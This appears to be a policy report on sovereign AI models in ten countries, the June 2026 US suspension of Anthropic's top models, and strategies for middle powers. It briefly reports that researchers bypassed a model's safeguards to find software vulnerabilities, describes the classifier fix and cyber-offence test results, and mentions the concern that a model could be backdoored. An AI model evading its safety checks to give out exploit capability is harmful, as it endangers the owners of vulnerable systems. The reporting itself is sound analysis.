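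The United Arab Emirates has tried several approaches. Falcon 180B, from a state research institute in Abu Dhabi, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and led a popular ranking of open models when it came out in 2023. The institute then turned to smaller models, and the largest in its 2025 Falcon-H1 series has 34 billion parameters. Another Abu Dhabi team, at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI, built its K2 Think reasoning model on Qwen in 2025. For the second version, in January 2026, the team switched to a 70-billion-parameter base it had trained itself, whereas Singapore has moved towards foreign bases.

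Since 2024 Japan's GENIAC programme has helped dozens of companies and laboratories pay for compute, and it has produced models such as Preferred Networks' PLaMo-100B. In December 2025 Japanese newspapers reported a much more concentrated plan to give about ¥1 trillion over five years to a new company involving SoftBank and Preferred Networks. The company would build a model with around a trillion parameters.

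Britain and Denmark mostly adapt existing models. British universities used Isambard-AI to improve an Nvidia model's Welsh, and the Danish Foundation Models project does similar work for Danish.

### The gap to the best models

The Artificial Analysis index also allows a rough international comparison. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57, and GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 50. Six months later, Motif 3 had not reached either score.

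| Model | Country | Index score | Share of Gemini 3.1 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February) | United States | 57 | 100% |
| GLM-5 (February) | China | 50 | 88% |
| Motif 3 (August) | South Korea | 47 | 82% |
| Upstage Solar Open2 (August) | South Korea | 37 | 65% |
| SK Telecom A.X K2 (August) | South Korea | 35 | 61% |
| LG K-EXAONE 2.0 (August) | South Korea | 31 | 54% |

South Korea's 95% target would have required a score of 54, even against the American model from February. The real gap in August was wider, since the leading developers had released better models by then. The comparison is approximate because Artificial Analysis sometimes changes its tests and scores aren't proportional to usefulness.

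*LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry called Motif 3 the best model from outside the United States and China and ranked it tenth in the world. The ranking probably counts companies rather than models, since American and Chinese developers each have several models near the top. If the ministry is right, every ranked model from Mistral, Cohere and the Emirates scored below 47 in August.

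Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that month that the Korean teams had narrowed the gap since the first round. Ryu also said in October that Anthropic's preview of Claude Mythos in April had moved the competition into a different phase. Both statements may be true, since a team can catch up with last year's models while falling further behind the newest ones.

### Building a frontier model together

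The essay on the OECD's site proposes that several mid-sized economies pool resources to train a model that none could afford alone, then give each member a copy to run on its own machines. Each country's share of the training cost would fall as more countries joined, and each could keep its most sensitive work within its borders. If a model cost $3 billion and ten countries split the cost equally, each would pay $300 million, less than a tenth of what South Korea plans to invest in its frontier project.

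The essay argues that the people and machines needed for a joint project already exist. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But this figure includes people who grew up in Canada or France and now work in California, and a joint project would have to persuade them to leave.

Computing power is a harder problem. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 chips. Adding Alps, Isambard-AI, Japan's ABCI 3.0, Denmark's Gefion and the H100s in France's Jean Zay brings the total to about 49,000, a quarter of the number in Colossus in March 2025. Even if they worked together perfectly, these machines would need about six months to perform 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and scientists could not use them for other work during that time. In practice they would take longer, because chips training the same model constantly exchange results,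 and long-distance connections are much slower than those inside a data centre. The essay points to a French-British project on training methods that let each centre keep its data on site. Such methods reduce the need to move data, but nobody has yet used them to train a frontier model across several countries. New European gigafactories would help more, if they open on time and their other users agree to make room for the training.

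Choosing a leader could be just as difficult. Mistral and Cohere have different investors and compete for the same customers, so France and Canada might each want their own company in charge. South Korea's competition led to repeated disputes about fairness even though all the teams were from one country. Ten governments would also have to agree on which languages to favour, who may sell the model and what happens when a member stops paying.

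The essay cites the physics laboratory CERN, the aircraft maker Airbus and the fusion project ITER as precedents, which are more encouraging about cooperation than about speed. Airbus took decades to match Boeing. ITER's members signed their agreement in 2006 and expect to begin research operations in 2034. Partners that spent even two years negotiating would find their original target well behind the frontier, and they would have to keep paying for new models after the first. The essay acknowledges this and calls for faster decision-making than past projects managed, but it doesn't explain how governments would achieve it.

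The joint project that European countries have agreed to is much smaller. OpenEuroLLM, a group of 20 universities, companies and computing centres, began work in 2025 on open models for European languages with a budget of €37.4 million. That budget is enough for several models the size of Apertus, but not for a frontier model.

### What Canada and Germany have committed

So far, the Canada–Germany alliance mainly commits the two governments to talk. They announced a Digital Alliance in December 2025. In February 2026 they signed a declaration of intent on AI and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance, which they hope other trusted partners will join. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) lists compute, research, commercialisation and skills as priorities, but includes no budget and no commitment to a shared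 machine or model. Work with LawZero, the Canadian non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer AI, is only a possibility.

According to the AI Governance Tracker, the declaration lists the development and adoption of "generative and frontier AI" among potential areas of cooperation, and officials will draw up a work plan. But the firmest early promise concerned quantum research. The two countries agreed to open a joint call for proposals in January 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany deepen their collaboration on advanced technologies* (2025).

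Companies have gone further than the governments. *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal* (Potter, 2026) reports that Cohere and the German developer Aleph Alpha announced a merger in April 2026 and signed the agreement in September, subject to regulators' approval. Germany's Schwarz Group, which owns Lidl, is one of Cohere's main investors. The merger would give Canada and Germany an interest in the same developer. However, Aleph Alpha stopped trying to compete on the largest models in 2024, so it would add customers and engineers more than frontier capability.

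### Whether national models are worth the cost

Language is the most common argument for a national model. American and Chinese developers have little commercial reason to support Romansh or Khmer well, and a public project can collect text that they would never pay for. But a country can also benefit from adapting an existing model. AI Singapore, which runs SEA-LION, reported that its version of Qwen led open models of up to 200 billion parameters on its own test of Southeast Asian languages. The case for training from scratch is stronger where the origin of the data matters, such as when a Dutch agency wants to be sure that a model wasn't trained on Dutch citizens' or publishers' text without permission.

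Secrecy is a good reason to run a model on domestic machines, but not necessarily to build one. A defence ministry can run a downloaded Mistral or Qwen model without sending data abroad. It might still worry that a foreign developer trained the model to behave badly in certain situations, which is very hard to rule out by testing. A domestic model with published training data reduces that worry.

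The skills argument has better evidence. All four teams in the second round of South Korea's competition produced models that Epoch AI classed as notable, and Motif did so with a small research staff. People who have trained a large model are also better able to adapt or test someone else's. The benefit depends on those people staying in the country, and a government could train many of them on smaller projects.

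Supporters also want a fallback if foreign supply stops. After Anthropic withdrew its top models from foreign markets in June 2026, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, warned that Europe risked "total irrelevance" without its own technology, according to AFP's *Europe risks 'total irrelevance' without sovereign tech* (2026). Gomez has a commercial interest in promoting an alternative, but the risk is real. For most services, a downloaded open-weight model would be enough. A domestic developer becomes essential only if foreign companies stop releasing open weights, because the downloaded models would then slowly go out of date.

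The widening gap is the strongest argument against a frontier project. South Korea has some of the best engineers and electronics companies in the world, but within about a year its government concluded that it could not reach its original target without far more money. Its new project will cost over 200 times as much as GPT-NL and still aims below the American frontier. Clingendael suggests that countries already behind on large models may do better with theoretical research and specialised applications.

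Governments may keep funding such projects anyway. *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making* (Wang, 2025) compared the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore and found that governments invested more when their leaders saw sharper international competition. A large budget may therefore reflect how threatened a government feels more than how much its country needs the model. On the evidence so far, projects like Apertus and SEA-LION cost little and do work that foreign developers have neglected. A national frontier model is expensive, and people have little reason to use it if they can download a better Chinese model.

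### National models in the ten countries

| Country | Main models | Kind | Weights | Public support | Meant to reach the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Welsh version of an Nvidia model | Adapted | Open | Time on Isambard-AI | No |
| France | Mistral Large 3, Medium 3.5 | Frontier contender | Large 3 open | Investment by Bpifrance and an EU fund | Yes |
| Canada | Cohere's Command models | From scratch, for business | Command A free for non-commercial use | Up to C$1.6 billion in equity | Not clearly |
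| Japan | PLaMo and others | Mostly from scratch, for Japanese | Varies | Compute subsidies; about ¥1 trillion reportedly planned | Only the planned model |
| South Korea | K-EXAONE 2.0, A.X K2, Solar Open2 | From scratch; frontier contender planned | Varies | $30 million of chip time per team for six months; 4.7 trillion won planned | Yes, originally; the new project targets Chinese open models |
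| Singapore | SEA-LION | Adapted since 2024 | Open | S$70 million programme | No |
| Netherlands | GPT-NL | From scratch, for Dutch | Paid licence for professional use | €13.5 million | No |
| Denmark | Danish Foundation Models | Adapted | Open | Research grants | No |
| Switzerland | Apertus | From scratch, for research and public use | Open | Time on Alps | No |
| United Arab Emirates | Falcon, K2 Think | From scratch and adapted | Open | State research institutes | Falcon 180B came closest; later models are smaller |

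## Access to American frontier models and the June 2026 suspension

Few countries have a model near the frontier, so most governments and companies that want the best models use American ones. Until June 2026 they could treat that access like any other software subscription. Then the US government barred all foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, with immediate effect. The suspension lasted less than three weeks, but it was the first real test of how well other states' policies work when they lose access.

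### Four routes to a frontier model

A ministry or hospital ordinarily uses an American frontier model through a service open to the public. It opens an account with the developer or goes through a cloud company such as Amazon, and pays for what it uses. The developer can close the account, the cloud company can drop the model, and the US government can order either of them to stop providing access.

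A government contract adds negotiated terms, for example on price or where the data stays, but gives little protection against an order from Washington. *Sovereign by necessity?* points out that continuity plans usually deal with suppliers that fail, whereas in June the supplier was working normally and the law forbade it to deliver. Customers usually had no contractual remedy.

Some governments also get early access to models for testing, as the UK does through its AI Security Institute. The developer can withdraw this access, and a health service could not use it to run its services.

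The narrowest route to access is a programme for selected partners. In April 2026 Anthropic started one, Project Glasswing, for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company would not release publicly because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. Partners use the model to find and fix flaws in software that many others depend on. Anthropic chooses the partners and sets their security requirements, but the June suspension showed that the US government can overrule its choices.

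All four routes normally end at computers that an American company controls, so a single order can close them together.

### From the first partners to the shutdown

Glasswing began with about 50 partners, who had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by the start of June. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in "more than 15 countries", according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) puts the number of countries at 15. Anthropic did not name the countries, but The Free Press Journal lists Canada, France, Japan and South Korea among them. *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* (Rieger, 2026) reports that the Canadian government itself gained access in June.

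On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners.

At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to cut off "all users in all regions", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026).

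Some partners kept access to the older Mythos Preview. Outlook Business reports that Cisco and the security company Dragos confirmed they could still use it, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been invited but could no longer get access. Early access therefore seems to have mattered more than being an ally. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) says that partners' research stopped immediately, but the two companies' own confirmation is better evidence.

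The directive used export law in a new way. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department treated remote use of a model as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised companies that using cloud software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. The directive cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models, but it required a licence for every foreign person worldwide. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Even if the courts reject this use of export law, Congress could grant the department the power, and a bill to do so was already pending.

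Accounts of what prompted the directive differ. Anthropic traces it to a report in which Amazon researchers got round Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Tech Policy Press also reports that Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to officials. But according to *Claude Fable 5 suspension*, the Washington Post reported that the cause was a South Korean telecoms company with access to Mythos and suspected ties to China. The Amazon explanation has more direct support, though both could be true, since officials might have worried about the bypass and about who could use it.

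OpenAI soon faced restrictions too, but by request rather than order. Two White House offices asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied on 26 June. It says in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it shared the partners' names with the government, and that such a process should not become the long-term default.

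### Why access returned

Access came back in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* cites a report that these were more than 100 institutions. All of them were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Foreign partners did not regain Mythos 5 then, because Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government. Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI set the general release of GPT-5.6 for 9 July.

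Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest explanation. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models, quick warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research.

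Anthropic also says that the bypass exposed no unusual capability. In its tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the one working attack in the report. If so, the new classifier fixed a minor problem, and the promises to Washington may have mattered at least as much as the classifier. Anthropic has an interest in making the bypass look minor. Lutnick said publicly only that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

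For other governments, the reasons for restoring access were almost as unhelpful as the reasons for the ban. Washington published no test that a model or a country had to pass. Allied governments lobbied during those weeks but received no exemption before the general release.

### How governments responded

**France** used the episode to its diplomatic advantage. President Macron, who was hosting the G7 summit in Évian that week, called the ban "strictly nationalist". According to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026), he led talks with other leaders and technology executives about supplying the best models through "trusted partners". The Next Web's *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France* reports that representatives of several G7 countries raised the same idea with Lutnick.

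At home, French officials mostly argued for speeding up existing efforts. Three days after the ban, *Dependence Day?* (2026), by the French AI and Digital Council, an official advisory body, described it as a step towards making such cut-offs normal. The council also complained that Europe was at times too slow to carry out its own plans. The EU's gigafactories and sovereign cloud contracts predate June. Planning for a Franco-German AI centre probably does too, since DW reported within days of the ban that the two research institutes behind it were about to sign. Later in the year, an EU-backed fund invested in Mistral in September, and the Paris Call followed in November. France had the best European fallback in Mistral Large 3.

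**Canada** had only just gained access to Mythos when the ban came. Prime Minister Mark Carney warned against accepting the decision without diversifying suppliers, and Aidan Gomez of Cohere called it a "massive wake-up call". In October the government announced its investment of up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere. This is the largest of the ten governments' new commitments that closely match what their leaders said in June. But Canada was already paying for domestic compute and had formed its technology alliance with Germany in February, so the ban may have mainly increased spending on a policy Canada was already pursuing.

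**The United Kingdom** had unusually good access before the ban. Its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but British users lost the model along with everyone else. The Next Web cites a Telegraph report that Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend lobbying for an exemption, and that a source close to President Trump said there was "zero chance" of one. The government denied the report.

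Much of what Britain might now present as a response was already under way. The government's Sovereign AI Unit had begun its £500 million investment phase in April, and *Sovereign by necessity?* mentions a group of British companies building an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI for release in late 2026. Britain and the United States continued to cooperate on testing despite the dispute. On 23 July the British institute and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model.

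**South Korea** made the largest new financial commitment, its 4.7 trillion won frontier project. Vice Minister Ryu's remark about the April preview of Mythos suggests that the government may have been reacting to the model's capabilities rather than to losing access to it in the suspension. South Korean companies, including Samsung, were already Glasswing partners.

For the remaining six countries, the AI models they could have run that weekend are better evidence than their ministers' statements. Switzerland, Japan and the Emirates had both domestic models and chips. Denmark had the chips but would have needed a foreign open-weight model, while Singapore and the Netherlands had models but few recent chips that were publicly owned. All six could have kept simple services running, but none had a domestic substitute for Mythos in cybersecurity.

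Neither of November's agreements, the San Francisco Declaration and the Paris Call, gives its signatories a right of access to a model. At most, a country that protects sensitive technology better under the San Francisco Declaration might become more acceptable to the US government as a partner.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led group of countries that cooperate on the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The US State Department launched it in Washington on 12 December 2025. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed the founding declaration at the launch, and the United Arab Emirates signed in January 2026. The Netherlands attended the first summit without signing, although its chip-machine maker ASML is one of the most important companies in the supply chain. Canada took part as a guest. France initially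 opposed the initiative, and Denmark and Switzerland were not early signatories.

The declaration states shared aims but is not a treaty. Members say they will coordinate on investment, supply security and the protection of sensitive technology. The United States does not promise to supply them with any model.

The suspension tested this six months after the launch. Five of the ten countries had signed by then, and their citizens lost access to Fable 5 at the same time as French, Danish and Swiss users. When Mythos 5 came back on 26 June, the approved partners were American. Membership did not guarantee access, though it could still help with chip licences or give a country a hearing when Washington decides who counts as a trusted partner.

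### Trading data centres and supplies for access

The United Arab Emirates has made the clearest bargain. Under its 2025 AI partnership with the United States, it gets American chips and a planned five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, which includes Stargate UAE. In return, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. The White House also said the UAE would finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites an estimate that the country has put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024.

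These terms cover hardware and location but do not give the Emirates an enforceable right to any particular model, and the June directive had no exception for the country. The directive was only a partial test of the bargain because the Emirates' main American partner is OpenAI, whose existing models kept running throughout, and a directive against OpenAI would be a much harder test.

Saudi Arabia's state company HUMAIN follows a similar model with more than $100 billion in planned investment. Kenya offers geothermal power to foreign partners who build data centres there. Both countries gain capacity on their own territory, but foreign companies still supply the hardware or the platforms.

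A country could instead try to bargain with goods that American AI companies need. *Sovereign by necessity?* mentions ASML's chip-making machines, Taiwan's chip production and China's processed minerals as possible leverage. Such leverage works much better before a dispute, when a country can use it to negotiate written terms on access, than in an emergency. If the Netherlands stopped exporting ASML's machines, ASML would lose sales while chip factories kept running on the machines they already had, perhaps for years, whereas the United States can cut off a model the same evening.

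### Continuity agreements and tested fallbacks

*Sovereign by necessity?* (August 2026), by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey, sets out what those terms might be. Allied governments would seek published criteria for restricting a model, prior consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if supply stops. They already negotiate security of supply this way in energy and defence. Woodward and Rogoyski also suggest that deals for American chips and cloud services should include enforceable guarantees of continued access.

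The obvious weakness is enforcement, because the United States would almost certainly keep an exception for national security, the ground it used in June. A right to be consulted might still be useful, since a few days' notice would let a hospital switch models in an orderly way. A government that had published its criteria would also find it harder to ban a model over a fault that competing models shared.

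For that reason the paper recommends supplementing agreements with at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and an open-weight model on domestic machines. In practice, choosing different producer countries means using both American and Chinese suppliers, which many defence ministries would not accept.

The fallback also has to work, and a government that has only downloaded the weights doesn't know whether it does. An organisation would store the weights itself, reserve enough chips to serve its users, and regularly move real tasks from the American model to the stored one. It could then compare error rates, rewrite instructions that the stored model handles badly, and measure how long the switch takes.

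Size is a practical obstacle. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its developer, Moonshot, recommends at least 64 accelerators to run it. Dividing each machine's chips by 64 gives a rough ceiling on the number of copies it could run:

- Singapore's 320 chips: 5 copies
- Denmark's Gefion: 23 copies
- Isambard-AI in Britain: 85 copies
- Alps in Switzerland: 168 copies

Older chips or slower connections between them would lower these numbers. Scientists would also have to give up the machines. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a dedicated national system would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. A $100 million system would cost about 3% as much as South Korea's planned frontier project.

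A model like Kimi K3 may be good enough for summarising documents or sorting security alerts, but its weaker performance would be a disadvantage in finding flaws before a well-equipped attacker does. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to get through. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. On a separate set of 41 recent vulnerabilities, it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, while the best closed models did so about 20 times. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got the same performance.

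Fallbacks could also come under political pressure. In July, reports emerged that the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, Nvidia, Mistral and others published a defence of open weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite. A restriction could stop American websites and cloud services from distributing the models, which is a good reason to download them early.

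Woodward and Rogoyski consider several objections to their concern about dependence. One is that export controls on software tend to leak, as American limits on encryption did in the 1990s. They reply that even a failing control can shut a country out for months while models improve quickly. Another is that AI's cyber abilities might level off, so an older model would stay good enough for longer. They think it unwise to plan on that, since the best public models completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack in early 2026 as they had 18 months before.

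The June suspension could be seen as an aberration, since American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad and the government reversed itself within weeks. Woodward and Rogoyski argue, however, that governments tend to reuse powers that have proved effective. The request to OpenAI two weeks later supports their view, though it too was temporary. Europe faced a similar problem with satellite navigation, and built Galileo because it could never be certain of access to the American GPS. But a satellite system lasts for many years, while a frontier model needs replacing within months, so the comparison supports having a fallback more than building a rival.

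They also warn against spending so much on AI that basic security suffers. Most successful attacks still exploit unpatched software and weak passwords, and fixing those would probably protect a country with little money more than any model would.

### The limits of a nineteen-day test

The suspension showed that the US government can cut off access to a frontier model within hours and may not exempt its allies, but a single case is not enough to estimate how often this will happen.

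The suspension was a weak test of national fallbacks. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few services can have depended on it, and customers could return to Anthropic's older models or use OpenAI's. A country with no fallback would have fared almost as well as Switzerland. A six-month ban on all American models would be a much better test, because stored models would become outdated and public machines would reach capacity.

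It is also hard to tell what the suspension caused. A budget announced in October may have been in preparation since spring. Better evidence would be a change to an existing plan, such as a new contract clause, a first failover exercise or a rule that gives hospitals priority on a national supercomputer. These changes cost little and would show that a government had learned something specific from the suspension.

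### Ten countries and the suspension

The fallback column covers models and public machines available in June 2026. "Not established" means the evidence is incomplete, not that the government did nothing.

| Country | Access or response in June | Fallback | New by December 2026 | Already under way | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Tested Fable 5 before release; reportedly sought an exemption, which the government denied | Foreign open-weight models on Isambard-AI | Paris Call; San Francisco Declaration | Sovereign AI Unit; national open-weight model; more public compute | Signed December 2025 |
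| France | Macron sought access through "trusted partners" | Mistral Large 3 | Paris Call; EU-backed investment in Mistral | EU gigafactories and sovereign cloud contracts | Initially opposed |
| Canada | Government had Mythos access; Carney urged diversification | Cohere's Command A | Up to C$1.6 billion for Cohere; Paris Call | Compute strategy; alliance with Germany | Guest at first summit |
| Japan | Organisations reportedly in the Mythos expansion | PLaMo and other models on ABCI 3.0 | Paris Call; San Francisco Declaration | Compute subsidies; reported ¥1 trillion model plan | Signed December 2025 |
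| South Korea | Companies in Glasswing, including Samsung | Several domestic models; about 13,000 state-funded chips | 4.7 trillion won frontier project; San Francisco Declaration | National model competition | Signed December 2025 |
| Singapore | Not established | SEA-LION, with 320 public H100s | San Francisco Declaration | SEA-LION; subsidised commercial cloud | Signed December 2025 |
| Netherlands | Not established | GPT-NL, with a few hundred recent public chips | Paris Call | GPT-NL release; Groningen AI factory | Attended first summit without signing |
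| Denmark | Not established | Foreign open-weight models on Gefion | Not established | Danish Foundation Models; EU AI factories | Not an early signatory |
| Switzerland | Not established | Apertus on Alps | Not established | Apertus and Alps | Not an early signatory |
| United Arab Emirates | Not established | Falcon and K2 Think | San Francisco Declaration | Stargate UAE and the wider American partnership | Signed January 2026 |

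## The strategies proposed for middle powers and the forecasts behind them

How much a country should spend to protect itself against another cut-off depends on how much better the best AI models will be than the alternatives in a few years. Losing access to the best model would be an inconvenience if anyone could download one almost as good. If nothing else came close, a country without access could fall behind in business, science and defence. Most strategies that analysts propose for middle powers depend on a forecast of this gap, although they don't always state it.

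### Carnegie's four scenarios

In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, set out four possible scenarios. Each combines fast or slow progress at the frontier with a large or small "frontier premium", meaning the advantage of the best models over cheap or open-weight alternatives.

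In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the premium is large. One company or a few build systems that rivals can't easily copy. Developers learn to prevent distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. Washington then has the means and motive to restrict access, as it did briefly in June 2026. For some middle powers, the best strategy is to hold a position in the supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off.

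For the other three scenarios, the names and the two variables suggest these strategies:

- **Tiered Access (slow progress, large premium).** The best models are clearly better, but the lead changes hands slowly. A country has time to negotiate its way into the group of trusted users, and can save its frontier access for the tasks that need it.
- **Transform or Die (fast progress, small premium).** Everyone can get powerful AI cheaply, so the winners are the countries that reorganise their companies and public services fastest. Access deals add little.
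- **Adopt for Advantage (slow progress, small premium).** AI is a useful technology that spreads at an ordinary pace. Good training and sensible purchasing matter most, and mistakes are easy to correct.

The two variables are related. Winter-Levy and colleagues point out that progress based on ever more compute would be fast and would also favour the country with the most compute. Faster progress can also increase the premium even if the lag stays the same. Suppose open-weight models always trail the best model by four months. If the best model gains two points a month on some test, the gap is eight points. If it gains four points a month, the gap is 16.

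The Carnegie paper concludes that leverage at supply-chain chokepoints is valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in the dangerous ones. This is plausible for the Netherlands, because ASML earns export income in any scenario. The conclusion is less helpful to Denmark, which would have to guess what will be scarce in the 2030s. The paper's examples of big bets, Taiwan's on semiconductors and China's on electric vehicles, both succeeded, so they don't show how many governments backed an industry that never became a chokepoint.

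### Importing frontier AI in exchange for scarce inputs

Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow who writes a blog on AI policy, makes the most developed case for buying frontier AI from abroad. His premise is that second-best AI won't be enough. He expects competition to become so tight that companies with slightly weaker models lose business, as slower traders already do in high-frequency finance. He also expects attackers to have near-frontier models, so defenders will need them too, and government offices to need good AI to handle large numbers of AI-written applications and legal challenges.

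Leicht's other main premise is that middle powers cannot build such models themselves, because they lack the capital, energy, chips and talent, and the leading models keep improving. They must therefore import them, but the standard ways of doing so are unreliable. Open-weight models are usually a generation behind, and an ordinary API contract lets the developer change the price or withdraw the model.

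His solution is "compute for access". A government helps an American developer build data centres in the country, and in return the developer guarantees models for the state and sets terms on which local companies can buy them. The UK–US Tech Prosperity Deal came closest, Leicht thinks, before it stalled. He matches each supply risk with its own protection:

- Against rising prices, a country needs contracts and software that make it easy to change models.
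- Against shortages, it needs several suppliers and some inference chips at home.
- Against a complete cut-off, it needs secure data centres for national security work and a weaker allied developer, such as Mistral, to fall back on.

Middle powers can trade more than data centres. Leicht's *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* advises countries to look for whatever becomes scarce when intelligence is cheap, such as chip-making equipment, industrial data, robots or factories. If AI doubles what a factory can produce, an American government competing with China gains more from allies that have factories. Forethought, a research organisation, makes a similar proposal and adds that developers lose more revenue from a cut-off when foreign customers use their frontier models heavily, and that middle powers could buy shares in the developers once they are listed. However, the US government, not the developer,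 ordered the cut-off in June. Commercial ties give a developer a reason to lobby for its foreign customers, but it cannot keep serving them if the government forbids it.

This strategy depends on a large frontier premium and on an American government that would usually rather sell than withhold. The case for it would be much weaker if open-weight models caught up on the tasks that matter most, or if Washington cut off a country that had signed such a deal. If the premium turns out to be small, the country will have given up land and scarce electricity for access to models only slightly better than those it could have downloaded. It would still have the data centres, but it might not have the right to run other models in them. Leicht has also co-written a report on how the United States could promote AI exports to its allies, so he is not neutral on whether they should buy.

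### Caffarra's objection

Leicht later extended the argument to industry and proposed that European manufacturers integrate American frontier models deeply into their factories. Europe would supply the machines, data and expertise, and would gain leverage because American developers would want a share of the results.

The competition economist Cristina Caffarra rejected this in October 2026. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, Caffarra (2026) argues that it would extend Europe's dependence from the cloud into the factory. She also objects to calling Europe a middle power, because the term makes it a supplicant. She repeated the case in a shorter November article, *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (Caffarra, 2026), where she says that profits go to the side with more bargaining power, which depends on what each side could do without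 the other. In her view, once a factory runs on one company's model and cloud, it has no alternative, and no contract will protect it for long. She cites the app stores as a precedent. Europeans expected fair terms because a store needs apps, but they didn't get them because there were only two stores for two million apps.

A simple bargaining example with invented numbers shows when she would be right. Suppose a factory earns 100 a year with a frontier model and would earn 80 with an open-weight one, so the frontier premium is 20. If the factory and the provider bargain equally well, they split the 20 and the factory keeps 90. A few years later, the model is part of every system in the plant, and switching would cost the equivalent of 30 a year, so the factory's alternative is worth only 50. When the contract comes up for renewal, the two sides split the remaining 50 and the factory keeps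 75, less than the 80 it could have had by using the open-weight model from the start.

If the split is even, integration leaves the factory worse off after renewal whenever the cost of switching exceeds the frontier premium. Leicht's earlier essays partly answer Caffarra, because software that lets one model replace another keeps the switching cost down. He also expects the premium to be large, while she says open-weight models have significantly narrowed the gap. A manufacturer could test both claims by running two models side by side in one plant and timing a switch.

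The app-store comparison is also imperfect, because a large manufacturer has more bargaining power than an app developer and several American companies would compete for its business. If Caffarra is wrong about the premium, European factories will lose customers to rivals with better models while Europe is still building the independent infrastructure she wants.

### Specialising or aligning with one power

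Chatham House, the British think tank, offers middle powers a choice of four strategies: specialise in part of the supply chain, align with the United States or China, share resources with similar countries, or hedge by mixing suppliers.

Specialising requires a forecast about a particular product, as well as about AI in general. A government has to predict which component developers will still need in ten years and whether competitors will be able to copy it. If a cheaper substitute appears, or a new chip design does without the component, the forecast fails and the country is left with an expensive niche industry and no leverage. The government must also keep the company that makes the component. Chatham House calls Google's purchase of the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014, for over $500 million, a major strategic loss, although people at the time saw it as a compliment to British AI.

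Alignment costs less at the start and gives faster access. Chatham House describes the Emirates as a valued partner that negotiated from strength, using capital and energy to obtain American technology. But it also calls alignment a bet that one superpower will stay both willing and able to supply its partners. The June suspension, which exempted no ally, is evidence against continued willingness, though it lasted 19 days, which is too short to refute the forecast. If the forecast is wrong, the country will find it hard to turn to the other superpower, because it will have cut itself off from that side's technology and adopted its partner's rules.

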